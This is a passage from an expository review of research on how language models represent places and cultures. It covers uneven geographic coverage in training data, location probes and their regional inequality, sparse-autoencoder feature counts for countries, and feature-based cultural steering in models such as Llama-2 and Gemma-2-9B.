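A web address may show where a page comes from, but not which places it describes. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) measures this more directly by identifying countries from image captions. English captions over-represented the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada and under-represented African and South American countries, while Japan was the most common country in Japanese captions. The mix of languages in a corpus therefore affects which places it covers, as well as which languages a model learns.

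### What filtering removes

Developers filter out much of the text they collect, which can change its geographical balance again. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested a filter like the one used for GPT-3 on American high-school newspapers. The filter favoured writing from larger schools and from urban areas with higher home values and better-educated residents.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examined the same question worldwide, using "about" pages to locate English-language websites. The filtering rules DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model removed 31% of pages from sites in Eastern Asia and 30% in Southern Asia, compared with 26% in Northern America and Northern and Western Europe. These gaps are small next to the hundredfold differences in the amount of text available. Language detectors caused further losses by rejecting some English pages from countries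 where English is not the main language, often because the pages mixed languages.

Newer filters may behave differently. *QuRating* (2024) used a language model to rate text quality and found weaker geographical trends, with a mild preference for European sites in ratings of writing style. There is little evidence about more recent filters, and a broad review, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), still relies on the 2022 and 2024 studies of whose text gets filtered out.

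Quality filters can also suit some languages better than others. *propella-1* (2026) compared six European languages and concluded that a single quality threshold could be too strict for some of them. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that one Arabic filter produced a slightly worse 1-billion-parameter model than no filtering. The Arabic result doesn't show which Arabic-speaking countries lost text.

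*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined English sentences that at least one of four filters for offensive content had flagged. A blocklist of sexual vocabulary flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans. Human annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they reviewed. Because the sample contains only flagged sentences, the 99.3% does not show how much text about Central America filtering removes overall.

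Even accurate figures for countries would miss groups within them. The United States as a whole is among the best-covered countries, but *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that open training corpora often under-represent and misrepresent African American Language.

### Ranking the places at risk

To predict which Algerian cities a model represents coarsely, a researcher should start by counting how often their names appear in the training data, in every language and spelling it is likely to contain. The public tool What's in My Big Data? can do this for several open corpora, including those used to train OLMo and GPT-J. If a model's training data is undisclosed, the researcher has to use a public web corpus as an approximation. The researcher should also count how often each city appears with its province, neighbours and customs, because the frequency of such pairs predicted linear representations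 better than the frequency of single names did.

Raw counts then need correcting for other meanings of a name. In English, the Algerian city of Constantine shares its name with a Roman emperor. If a search finds a million mentions, and 30 of 200 randomly chosen passages concern the city, the corrected estimate is 150,000, give or take roughly 50,000. For long lists, a geoparser can do much of this work by using context to match names to places. Lucy and colleagues used one that can tell Alexandria in Virginia from Alexandria in Egypt. A sample is still worth checking by hand, because a geoparser may be less reliable for obscure places.

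Next, the researcher should run each name through the model's tokenizer and flag any rare name that splits into many tokens, as well as any single-token name that is also a common word.

The final ranking should use broad bands, such as under 1,000 mentions and 1,000 to 10,000, because the counts are too uncertain for finer distinctions. A city whose mentions come mostly from one website belongs in a lower band than its total suggests. The researcher can then probe cities from every band, because testing only the lowest would not show whether frequency had predicted anything.

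Some predictions will fail because a model can answer accurately even when the relevant terms rarely appear together in its training data. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for a star 84% of the time, although each star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. Its causality score for that relation was 44%, so the model was evidently retrieving the facts in a way that the linear formula did not capture.

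A high number of mentions does not guarantee detail either. Ten thousand hotel listings for a beach resort may repeat the same few facts. Researchers have to test the model itself to find out how closely mentions or population track the errors of a location probe.

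## Measuring how precisely a model places locations

A location probe tests whether a model's concepts of places are as uneven as its training data. Latitude and longitude are convenient for this test because every town has them and researchers can look them up without recruiting local people.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how precisely Llama-2-7B places Surabaya. The researcher runs thousands of other place names through the model and saves the hidden state at the last token of each name. These states form a table A, with one row per place and 4,096 columns. Another table, Y, lists the true latitudes and longitudes. Ridge regression then finds the weights W that best turn states into coordinates:

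Ŵ = argmin_W (‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²) = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The term ‖Y − AW‖² adds up the squared errors. The term with λ penalises large weights, because a probe with 4,096 weights per coordinate could otherwise overfit its training places. The researcher chooses λ by testing values on training places left out of the fit. Multiplying Surabaya's state by Ŵ then gives a predicted position, which the researcher compares with the true one, about 7° south and 113° east.

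Doing this for every held-out place gives the score R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared errors to the squared deviations from the average position. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. Errors can be large even when the score is high, because the world is big. For places that had their own vector in a Wikipedia-based comparison, Barenholtz obtained an R² of about 0.9 for Llama-2-7B, yet half the predictions were off by more than 758 kilometres, which is farther than Surabaya is from Jakarta.

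### The original experiments on Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, set the pattern for later work. They collected 39,585 places worldwide, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City, including towns, lakes, schools and bridges. They probed Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion. The Llama-2 models did much better, probably because they were trained on more text.

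| Model | R², world | R², United States | R², New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |

Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. A nonlinear probe raised the world score of Llama-2-7B only from 0.881 to 0.897, so a linear probe already recovered most of the information that the nonlinear one could. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name reduced accuracy.

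Gurnee and Tegmark also tested whether a probe worked on countries excluded from its training set. They measured proximity error, the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to the target's true location than the target's own predicted position was. Random predictions would score 0.5. For Llama-2-7B, the error averaged 0.071 when the training set included other places in the same country and 0.170 when it excluded the whole country. The 70-billion-parameter model did only slightly better on excluded countries, at 0.164. The probes usually put an excluded country in roughly the right direction from the others, but not at the right distance.

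Excluding a type of place, such as natural landmarks, raised the error less, from 0.120 to 0.151 for Llama-2-7B. This suggests that the model encodes the positions of towns and landmarks in similar ways. Within New York City, excluding a borough raised the error to 0.473, almost as bad as guessing.

The world dataset favours well-documented places. Gurnee and Tegmark kept only places whose English Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years, which removed many of the places a model is most likely to represent coarsely. About a quarter of the names came with a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". A model can partly locate such a place from the state or province name, which probably helps American places more than most.

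### Smaller errors, larger relative gaps

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, used 39,504 places from the same dataset to test whether larger models are also more evenly precise across regions. They put each name into the question "Where is X in the world?", read the model's hidden state at the last token of the name and held out 20% of the places for testing. The study included eleven model families, such as GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, Llama-2 and BERT.

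Even tiny models contained some geographical information, and accuracy rose with size in every type of model. Training on many languages did not help. The multilingual XLM-R did worse than comparable models, and mGPT did slightly worse than Pythia models of the same size.

Larger models have longer hidden states, which might make locations easier for a probe to predict. Godey and colleagues tested this by repeating each state's numbers to double its length, and accuracy fell slightly. This is a weak test because repeated numbers give a linear probe no new information. Barenholtz ran a better test by compressing each state of Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B to 300 numbers. Llama-2-7B kept nearly all of its accuracy and its lead over Pythia-2.8B, so its longer state was not the main reason for that lead.

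Larger Pythia models had lower average squared error on every continent, but the gaps between continents did not shrink significantly. Relative inequality between countries and between continents increased with model size. Pythia-1B did worst in Oceania, South Asia and South America, and best around the latitudes of Europe and North America.

Godey and colleagues then compared the errors with several possible causes:

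- **Latitude.** Southern places had larger errors, although this correlation slowly weakened as the models grew. The rise in inequality therefore cannot be simply a widening gap between north and south.
- **Country mentions.** Places had smaller errors if their country's name appeared more often in a sample of the Pile, Pythia's training corpus. The correlation was mild, and it was not significant for the smallest model. Godey and colleagues counted only country names, because place names are often ambiguous, so mentions could not explain differences within countries.
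- **Population.** A place's population had no correlation with its error. More populous countries did get more mentions (a correlation of 0.52), but this did not carry over into better predictions for populous places.

### How inequality can rise as errors fall

Godey and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 when all values are equal and approaches 1 when a single value accounts for nearly the whole total. The standard formula for N values is

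G = Σᵢⱼ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2N Σᵢxᵢ)

where the sum in the numerator counts each pair in both orders. The following errors are invented to show how it works.

| Model | Error in Spain | Error in Algeria | Gap | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0.17 |
| Large | 2 | 8 | 6 | 0.30 |

For the small model, the differences add up to 10 + 10 = 20 and the denominator is 2 × 2 × 30 = 120, which gives 0.17. For the large model, the calculation is 12/40 = 0.30. The large model has smaller errors for both countries, and the gap between them narrows from 10 to 6. But Spain's error falls by 80% and Algeria's by only 60%, so Algeria's error goes from twice Spain's to four times Spain's.

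The fall from 20 to 8 matters most to someone choosing a model for use in Algeria. The Gini coefficient is more relevant to whether larger models will treat the two countries alike, and here it gives no reason to expect that they will.

Squaring the errors raises the Gini coefficient. Errors of 10 and 20 give 0.17, while their squares, 100 and 400, give 0.30. The formula printed in the paper lacks the usual 2 in the denominator, so it would give 0.33 and 0.60 instead. This may be a misprint, because the printed formula could reach almost 2 and Godey and colleagues describe 1 as the maximum. Either way, omitting the 2 doubles every value and cannot change which model's errors are more unequal.

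Some of the inequality may come from the probe instead of the model. Among the places in this dataset that Barenholtz assigned to continents, 9,614 were in Europe and 2,406 in Africa, so a probe has about four times as many European examples to learn from. Ridge regression also pulls uncertain predictions towards the average position of its training places. That average probably lies in the northern hemisphere, so the pull would add more error to the predicted location of an obscure town in New Zealand than to that of one in Turkey.

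Treating longitude as an ordinary number causes another problem. Fiji and Samoa are close together but on opposite sides of the 180° meridian, so a probe has to give them longitudes near opposite ends of the scale. This may account for some of the large errors in Oceania. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by training probes to minimise error measured as distance over the Earth's surface, but Godey and colleagues used squared errors in degrees.

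### Whether the map is in the model or the probe

A model could pass this test without an internal map. Gurnee and Tegmark give the example of a model with a separate feature for each country. A probe could learn each country's average coordinates from the places in its training data, then assign them to every new place with that country's feature. The coordinates would come from the probe's training data, because the model would represent only which country a place is in.

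Much of the accuracy comes from country membership, as Barenholtz's comparison with country averages showed. Barenholtz also replaced each Llama-2-7B prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country. This discarded all the probe's information about positions within countries, yet R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

Barenholtz also excluded whole continents from the probe's training data. Llama-2-7B scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, worse than predicting the average. This test is harder than excluding one country, because a probe trained without Algeria can still learn from Morocco and Tunisia. It also partly tests the probe, which may be unable to learn how the model's internal scale extends to a missing continent.

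Ordinary word associations can explain much of what the probe detects. Barenholtz found that static vectors for Wikipedia articles, which are made without processing the name in context, reached an R² of 0.79, about the same as Pythia-2.8B. Llama-2-7B was more precise, with a median error of 758 kilometres compared with 2,448 kilometres for the article vectors.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how such associations can produce coordinates. Suppose that, once the popularity of each name is taken into account, how often two places appear together depends only on the distance between them:

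Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼC(dᵢⱼ)

Here Pᵢⱼ is how often places i and j appear together, Pᵢ and Pⱼ are how often each appears, and C is a function of the distance dᵢⱼ between them. Word vectors learned from such counts vary in waves across the map. Long waves give a linear probe a place's rough position, and shorter waves add detail. In the one-dimensional cases that Karkada and colleagues solved exactly, such as time, the shorter waves were weaker. If the same is true of places, it would help explain why Llama-2-7B's representations separate countries well but contain little information about positions within them.

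Another check is to compare the trained model with an untrained one. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports an R² of 0.988 for a model trained on Manhattan intersections, but the same network with random parameters scored 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude. A score of about 0.5 may therefore not be evidence of learning.

### Location and culture

A model could place the Algerian city of Oran to within a kilometre without having learned anything about weddings there, so accurate coordinates are not evidence of cultural knowledge. Distance is also a poor guide to cultural similarity. Buenos Aires is about 17 times as far from Madrid as Oran is, but much closer to it in language.

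The probe may even succeed by using cultural or linguistic clues. In the static vectors that Barenholtz examined, names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising", and those of western places to words associated with American universities. "Dengue" was among the words most associated with southern places. A probe can estimate a town's position from such associations without any information about how people there live.

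The location probe is most useful as a screening test. If a model's states don't separate Oran from Constantine even by location, it is worth checking whether they separate the cities' food or dialects. That check is still needed when the location score is good.

### Whether the model uses location

Chen and colleagues altered the location information in GPT-Neo, which has 1.3 billion parameters, and measured the accuracy of its answers about a city's country. Moving the hidden states towards the correct coordinates raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving them away reduced it to nearly zero.

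Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-Neo was already using the information about as well as it could. Alternatively, the harmful changes may have been larger. Movement towards the right answer slows as the probe's error approaches zero, but movement away has no such limit and may damage unrelated information. Random noise had no effect on a separate classifier trained to name the country from GPT-Neo's states, but Chen and colleagues did not report how noise affected the model's own next word.

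A more specific test moved Tokyo's state towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan, China and South Korea, although its answer did not change. General damage to the state would be unlikely to raise scores for South American countries in particular, so this is better evidence that location matters. The test still measured the added classifier's output, not GPT-Neo's own answer.

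Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons in Llama-2-7B whose activity tracked location. They set two of these neurons to zero and looked for the passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one neuron, the word to be predicted was "Europe" in five of the top ten passages. For the other, most of the top passages concerned tropical climate types. The model evidently uses these neurons to make distinctions much broader than those between neighbouring towns.

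Later work has tested whether researchers can change one fact a model represents about a city without changing others. *SAEBench* (2025) describes an ideal intervention as one that would make a model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. *MIB* (2025) reports that researchers can generally locate and separate a city's country, continent and language inside models. This is good evidence about how models represent which country a city is in, but it does not show that they calculate with latitude and longitude.

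A direct test would move a model's internal state gradually along a latitude direction and check whether its answer shifted correspondingly. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) found single directions that have this graded effect on numeric facts. Comparing the effect for Spanish and Algerian towns would show whether a model uses its location information equally well in both countries.

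### Spatial patterns without a probe

Researchers can also look for geography in a model without training a probe, which might learn the locations itself instead of finding them in the model. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, tested whether nearby places produced similar internal values in Mistral-7B-Instruct. They used 6,294 places in the United Kingdom, 9,959 in Italy and 4,090 in four north-eastern US states.

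Their measure, Moran's I, captures spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbours to have similar values:

I = (N / Σᵢⱼwᵢⱼ) × Σᵢⱼwᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here xᵢ is the value for place i, x̄ is the average, and wᵢⱼ is a weight that is higher for nearby pairs. A score near zero means there is no spatial pattern, and a clearly positive score means that nearby places tend to have similar values. De Sabbata and colleagues examined 12,288 internal values across three layers, and 1,841 of them (15%) had a statistically significant score of at least 0.3.

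The prompts probably created some of this pattern. Each prompt named a larger area after the place, and De Sabbata and colleagues averaged the values over all the prompt's tokens. The prompts for towns in New York State therefore all included the words "New York", which would make their averages similar even if the model contained no information about the towns. Shared wording alone doesn't explain why one value rose from northern to southern Italy, because those prompts named only towns and provinces. But that rise could reflect information about the provinces and not the towns.

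A sparse autoencoder trained on the middle layer had 32,768 features, but only roughly 155 of them responded to any place in the dataset. Of those, 67, or about four in ten, had a strong spatial pattern, including one for southern Italy and one for large cities.

All three areas are well documented, so the results do not show whether patterns are weaker for under-represented places. Researchers could compare Moran's I for Spanish and Algerian towns, using only the town names so that shared province names could not produce the result.

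### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the inequality test by Godey and colleagues on the hidden states of a model released in 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether larger relative gaps still accompany better overall accuracy. Barenholtz's recent work uses older models, Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, and does not compare errors by country under an ordinary split of the data.

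Newer models still contain geographical information, but fine detail is harder to find. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) found signs that voyage-3-large, a model that turns text into vectors for search, represents longitude as a loop. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how several models, including GPT-OSS, represent locations within Los Angeles. Without additional training on the task, the models' internal states showed little coherent spatial organisation.

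Closed models also answer much more accurately about countries than about cities. In *GPSBench* (2026), GPT-5.1 identified the country from a pair of coordinates 81.1% of the time, the province 61.2% and the city 12.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 96.5% for countries and 23.0% for cities. *GPSBench* gives the model coordinates and asks for names, which is the reverse of the probe, so a wrong answer doesn't mean that the city's hidden state lacks its position.

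Comparisons of models' answers across regions give mixed results. *ListQA* (2026) found that every model family it tested scored lowest on Africa and Asia, while *Around the World in 24 Hours* (Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher, 2025) found no clear regional pattern on questions about time and place. Both studies measured answers, so neither can replace a test of hidden states.

Repeating that test on current open-weight models would be fairly easy. Researchers should use equal numbers of training places from each country, include places with little Wikipedia traffic, and remove state and province names. They should measure errors in kilometres and report them alongside the Gini coefficient, so that readers can tell whether predictions for a country are getting worse or just improving more slowly than those for other countries.

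## Counting the features a model has for a place or culture

A sparse autoencoder learns its own list of features, whereas a location probe finds only the property its designer chose. Researchers can therefore use an autoencoder to see which places a model has features for, and how many each place has. But the count depends on the autoencoder as well as on the model.

### How an autoencoder takes a hidden state apart

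Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model of undisclosed size. They took hidden states x from halfway through the model. The autoencoder first works out how active each feature is:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

It then rebuilds the state from the active features:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here eᵢ is the pattern that detects feature i, dᵢ is the direction the feature contributes, and bᵢ and c are constants. Training adjusts all of them to minimise

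‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each state from few features. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The researchers trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the hidden states. Many features were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead features made up 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, leaving roughly 1, 2.7 and 12 million live features.

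For the same model, the smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven, so the increase came entirely from the dictionary. This is called feature splitting, where a larger dictionary replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones that point in similar directions. In the largest dictionary, the closest neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge feature included features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, while those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were farther away.

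Even Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary was incomplete. They found features in it for only about 60% of London boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list every borough and name dozens of streets in many of them.

San Francisco's eleven features can't be compared with a count for a place such as Rwanda, because the study did not count features for Rwanda or compare regions. The study does give a reason to expect a difference, which is that a dictionary tends to leave out whatever its training text rarely mentions.

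### How often a town must appear

Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) to find out what determines whether a concept gets a feature. Frequent names nearly always had a feature, and rare ones seldom did. In all three dictionaries, a name had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features.

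With 12 million live features, the threshold is a little below one mention per 12 million tokens. A town mentioned once per 5 million tokens is at more than twice the threshold and will probably have a feature. A town mentioned once per 100 million tokens is about eight times too rare, and the dictionary would need nearly 100 million live features for the town to have an even chance of having one.

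| Dictionary | Live features | Feature for a town named once per 5 million tokens | Feature for a town named once per 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | Somewhat less than even | Very unlikely |
| 34 million | 12 million | Better than even | Unlikely |

A researcher who looked only at the smallest dictionary might conclude that the model had no concept of the first town, but the largest dictionary would probably contain a feature for it.

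The public dictionaries for open-weight models are much smaller. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection for its Gemma 2 models, includes many with about 16,000 features. If the same rule applies to them, which Templeton and colleagues did not test, they will mostly have features for things that appear at least once every 16,000 tokens or so. That includes some countries and perhaps a few world capitals, but hardly any provincial towns. The two main studies of cultural features both use dictionaries of this size for Gemma-2-9B, so they are better at showing whether the model separates countries than how much detail it has within one.

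### Fourteen cultures compared

*Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Zou, Jiao and Hu, 2026) looks for cultural features in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. It covers 14 cultures, including Spain, Algeria, Indonesia, Ethiopia, Assam and Northern Nigeria, and uses 1,500 questions for each, drawn from value surveys and datasets of everyday knowledge.

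They gave every feature a specificity score for each culture C:

ν = μ_C − γ_C

where μ_C is the feature's average activity on prompts about C and γ_C is its average over the other 13 cultures. A second score, Δ = μ_C − μ₀, subtracts the average on the same questions with the culture left out. Suppose a feature averages 6 on questions about Ethiopia, 1 on the other cultures and 0.5 on questions that name no culture. Its scores are 5 and 5.5, so it looks Ethiopian. A feature for sport that averages 6 in every case scores zero on both.

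The highest-scoring features were fairly stable across wordings. They overlapped more between five rewordings of one statement than between unrelated statements about different cultures. In a harder test, Zou and colleagues compared questions with fill-in-the-blank sentences. In the final layers, the top five features for a culture overlapped by about 25% between the two formats, compared with under 10% for different cultures. Overlap here is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in both sets combined, so 25% means that two of the five were the same.

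However, every rewording in their examples kept the country's name. A feature that detects the word "Ethiopia" would pass this test without containing anything about Ethiopian life. The Google DeepMind study *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* found that when its researchers selected features in Gemma-2-2B using only statements that contained the country's name, 14.1% of the features came from the first layer, where a state reflects little beyond the word itself. Adding statements without names cut this to 0.2%.

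Zou and colleagues also removed features to see whether the model needed them. To remove a feature with direction d, they subtracted the part of the hidden state that lay along it:

x′ = x − d̂(d̂ · x)

where d̂ is d scaled to length 1. Removing the top ten features at layer 23 of Gemma-2-9B reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about culture from about 0.57 to 0.31. With four options, guessing would give 0.25, so the model lost most of its ability to answer. Removing ten random features made little difference.

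The model clearly relied on those ten features for the task, but the comparison with random features makes the evidence that they are cultural look stronger than it is. Random features are mostly inactive, so removing them changes almost nothing. The top ten were among the most active, and some may have helped the model handle multiple-choice questions of any kind. Better controls would be removing ten equally active features with low specificity scores, or testing the model on arithmetic with the top ten removed.

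### Equal strength, unequal detail

Zou and colleagues found that naming a culture raised the activity of its top features by similar amounts for all 14 cultures, though the features themselves differed. The results were similar in almost all layers of both models. This suggests that under-represented cultures do not simply have weak features, since their names would then be expected to produce less activity.

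This rules out the simplest account, that a model's features for Ethiopia are weaker versions of its features for Spain, but it does not show that the model represents both countries in equal detail. One strong Ethiopia feature is enough to tell Ethiopia from Spain, but it would respond the same way to Addis Ababa and a village in Tigray. Comparing detail would require counting distinct features for things within each country, which a specificity score for whole countries does not do.

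Strength does vary between languages. *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared feature activity in other languages with activity in English, across the 26 layers of a model. The average ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.57 across languages. The model scored lower on three standard benchmarks in languages with a larger gap, with correlations of −0.93 to −0.95. Zou and colleagues worked mainly with English text, which may explain why they saw no such gap. A model could respond strongly to "Ethiopia" in an English sentence and weakly to a whole sentence in Amharic.

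### Finding the features that tell countries apart

The Google DeepMind researchers ranked all the features together, by how much each one reveals about which of 22 countries a statement describes. They used mutual information:

I(A; C) = Σ P(a, c) log₂ [P(a, c) / (P(a)P(c))]

where a is a feature's activity, c is the country, and the sum covers every combination of the two. With base-2 logarithms the result is in bits.

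In a dataset with equal numbers of statements about Spain and Egypt, a feature that is active on half the statements about each country scores 0 because it doesn't help identify the country. A feature that is active on every statement about Spain and none about Egypt scores 1 bit. One that is active on half the statements about Spain and none about Egypt scores 0.31 bits.

The researchers applied this to 4,334 statements and recorded each feature's highest activity in each statement. They kept the top-ranked features, stopping when their scores added up to a tenth of the total. They used a country's average activity on these features as its profile.

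This ranking favours broad features. With 22 countries and about 197 statements for each, a feature active on every Egyptian statement and no others scores 0.27 bits, while one active on a single statement about Nubian weddings scores 0.001. The method will almost certainly discard the second feature, even though it may be the sort of detail that a fine-grained concept of Egypt contains.

The hidden states did contain information about countries. Even after the researchers removed country names, a probe on Gemma-2-9B identified the country of a statement with an F1 score of 53.2%, compared with 4.5% for guessing. F1 accounts for both missed and false identifications. The probe's mistakes often involved neighbouring or culturally related countries.

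Like the East Asian group described earlier, the countries of the British Isles shared features, as did those of continental Europe. Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey shared a feature for olives and olive oil. A tea feature was active for 18 of the 22 countries, most strongly for England, China and Turkey. An autoencoder can find features for concepts that researchers would be unlikely to think of probing for, such as olive oil.

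The features listed as distinctive of single countries varied a great deal in how specific they were.

| Country | Some of its most distinctive features in Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|
| France | French culture and cuisine; French dishes |
| India | India and related organisations; Indian culture and cuisine |
| Russia | Sanctions and international relations |
| Turkey | Middle Eastern cuisine; Islam |
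| Egypt | Islam (the same feature as Turkey's); Egyptian history and culture |
| South Korea | Asian ethnicities and cultures; Chinese people and culture |
| Thailand | Asian ethnicities and cultures; African countries and geography |

The entries for South Korea, Thailand and Egyptian history come from the early layers, which respond mostly to individual words. The descriptions come from Neuronpedia, a public website where a language model labels features automatically, and some may be wrong. The "African countries" feature listed for Thailand seems to be either mislabeled or a feature with several meanings. Still, the pattern fits the idea that in a small dictionary, well-documented countries have their own features and others have regional ones. The sanctions feature in Russia's entry shows a different weakness, since it is distinctive of Russia but concerns what foreign governments do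 to the country.

### The countries a model defaults to

The same profiles can measure a model's default culture. The researchers gave Gemma-2-9B creative prompts that named no country, such as a request for a short story about a boy and his kite. They then compared the feature activity a(y) of each response y with every country's profile p_c, after subtracting the average profile μ from both:

score(y, c) = cos(a(y) − μ, p_c − μ)

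The United States scored highest for 33.1% of the responses and the United Kingdom for 26.9%. When the prompt included a sentence such as "I am from Egypt", these shares fell only to 19.8% and 15.5%.

An English-speaking default agrees with what Arif and colleagues found in the answers of three other models. The exact percentages are less reliable, because every response had to match one of 22 countries, with no option for text that has no particular culture. The prompts were also in English, and one asked about the *Titanic*, a British ship bound for New York. A bland story may resemble the American or British profile just because it is written in English.

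### Steering towards a country

If the profiles contain real information about countries, adding one to the model's hidden states should produce more local answers. The researchers first subtracted the average profile of the other 21 countries from the target's:

δ = p_target − p̄_others

They then used the autoencoder's feature directions, the rows of W, to turn this difference into a change to the hidden state:

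h′ = h + αWᵀδ

The strength α was 0.25, 0.5 or 1 depending on the country, and they made the change at every layer.

The paper's toy example, with features for rice, baseball and tea, shows a side effect of the formula. Japan's profile is (4.67, 0, 1.67), the United States' is (0, 4.33, 0) and the United Kingdom's is (0, 0, 5). Steering towards Japan subtracts the average of the other two, (0, 2.17, 2.5), from Japan's profile and adds the result, (4.67, −2.17, −0.83). This promotes rice and suppresses baseball, as intended, but it also suppresses tea, because the United Kingdom's high tea score raises the average above Japan's. The formula promotes what distinguishes a country from the others, which can differ from what is common there.

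Two language models compared steered responses with responses to a prompt that named the country. Across all countries, they judged the steered response more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and the prompted response more faithful in 24%. They preferred the steered response for the rarity of its cultural details in 53% of comparisons and the prompted response in 17%. Results on faithfulness differed widely by country.

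| Country | Steering better | Tie | Naming the country better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 19 | 3 | 3 |
| South Korea | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| India | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| United States | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Russia | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Israel | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Egypt | 5 | 9 | 11 |

Egypt did worst, but when the researchers combined steering with the country's name, it improved to 13 wins, 7 ties and 5 losses against the name alone. They don't settle on a cause. Egypt's profile may rely on features it shares with Turkey, such as the one for Islam, so that steering moves the model towards the Middle East in general and the name specifies Egypt. Thailand's result weakens this explanation, because its listed features were at least as vague and it gained the most.

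The judges may also have rewarded exoticism. Asked to review an imaginary gadget for a user from India, the unsteered model invented a chai maker. Steered without the country's name, it invented a "Spiritual Plasma Cooker" with a turmeric aroma. The judges gave both 7 out of 10 for faithfulness, but gave the cooker 6 for rarity and the chai maker 2. For Egypt, using both the country's name and steering turned the boy with the kite into Ka-Ra, whose kite has hieroglyphs and an image of the god Horus on it. Few modern Egyptians would recognise themselves in this story, but it outscored one about a boy called Youssef.

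Zou and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring multiple-choice answers. They steered with twice the average direction of the features behind correct answers about a culture, minus the average direction of the features behind wrong answers. Averaged over the eight cultures they list, accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.53 to 0.62 for Gemma-2-9B. These averages are recalculated from the individual results because the ones printed in the paper do not match them. A cultural prompt did nearly as well, with 0.65 and 0.59. Steering had a clearer advantage for Northern Nigeria, where it added three points in each model and the prompt added nothing. The features evidently influence answers about a culture, but for most countries steering with them improved accuracy little more than a prompt did.

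### Why a feature can be missing

Suppose a researcher finds forty features for Spanish towns and three for Algerian ones. The model's concepts of Algeria may be coarser, but the difference has at least three other possible explanations.

The count depends first on the text used to train the autoencoder, which may differ from the text used to train the model. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* that Gemma Scope's autoencoders were trained mainly on English, and suggest that English features may be more granular as a result. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders for the newer Qwen3 models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. If a model learned about Algerian weddings from Arabic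 forums, an autoencoder trained on little such text is unlikely to learn a feature for them.

Training an autoencoder on broader text can help it find more of a model's features. Andrylie and colleagues also examined Llama-3.2-1B with an autoencoder trained on several languages. Even in this very small model, they found Korean features for King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, and a Thai feature for the word "Thailand". Templeton and colleagues could not separate the effect of a concept's frequency in the model's training text from the effect of its frequency in the autoencoder's, because the two texts were so similar. A researcher could separate them by training two autoencoders on the same model, one with much more text about Algeria. Any Algerian features that appeared only in that autoencoder would represent concepts the other had missed.

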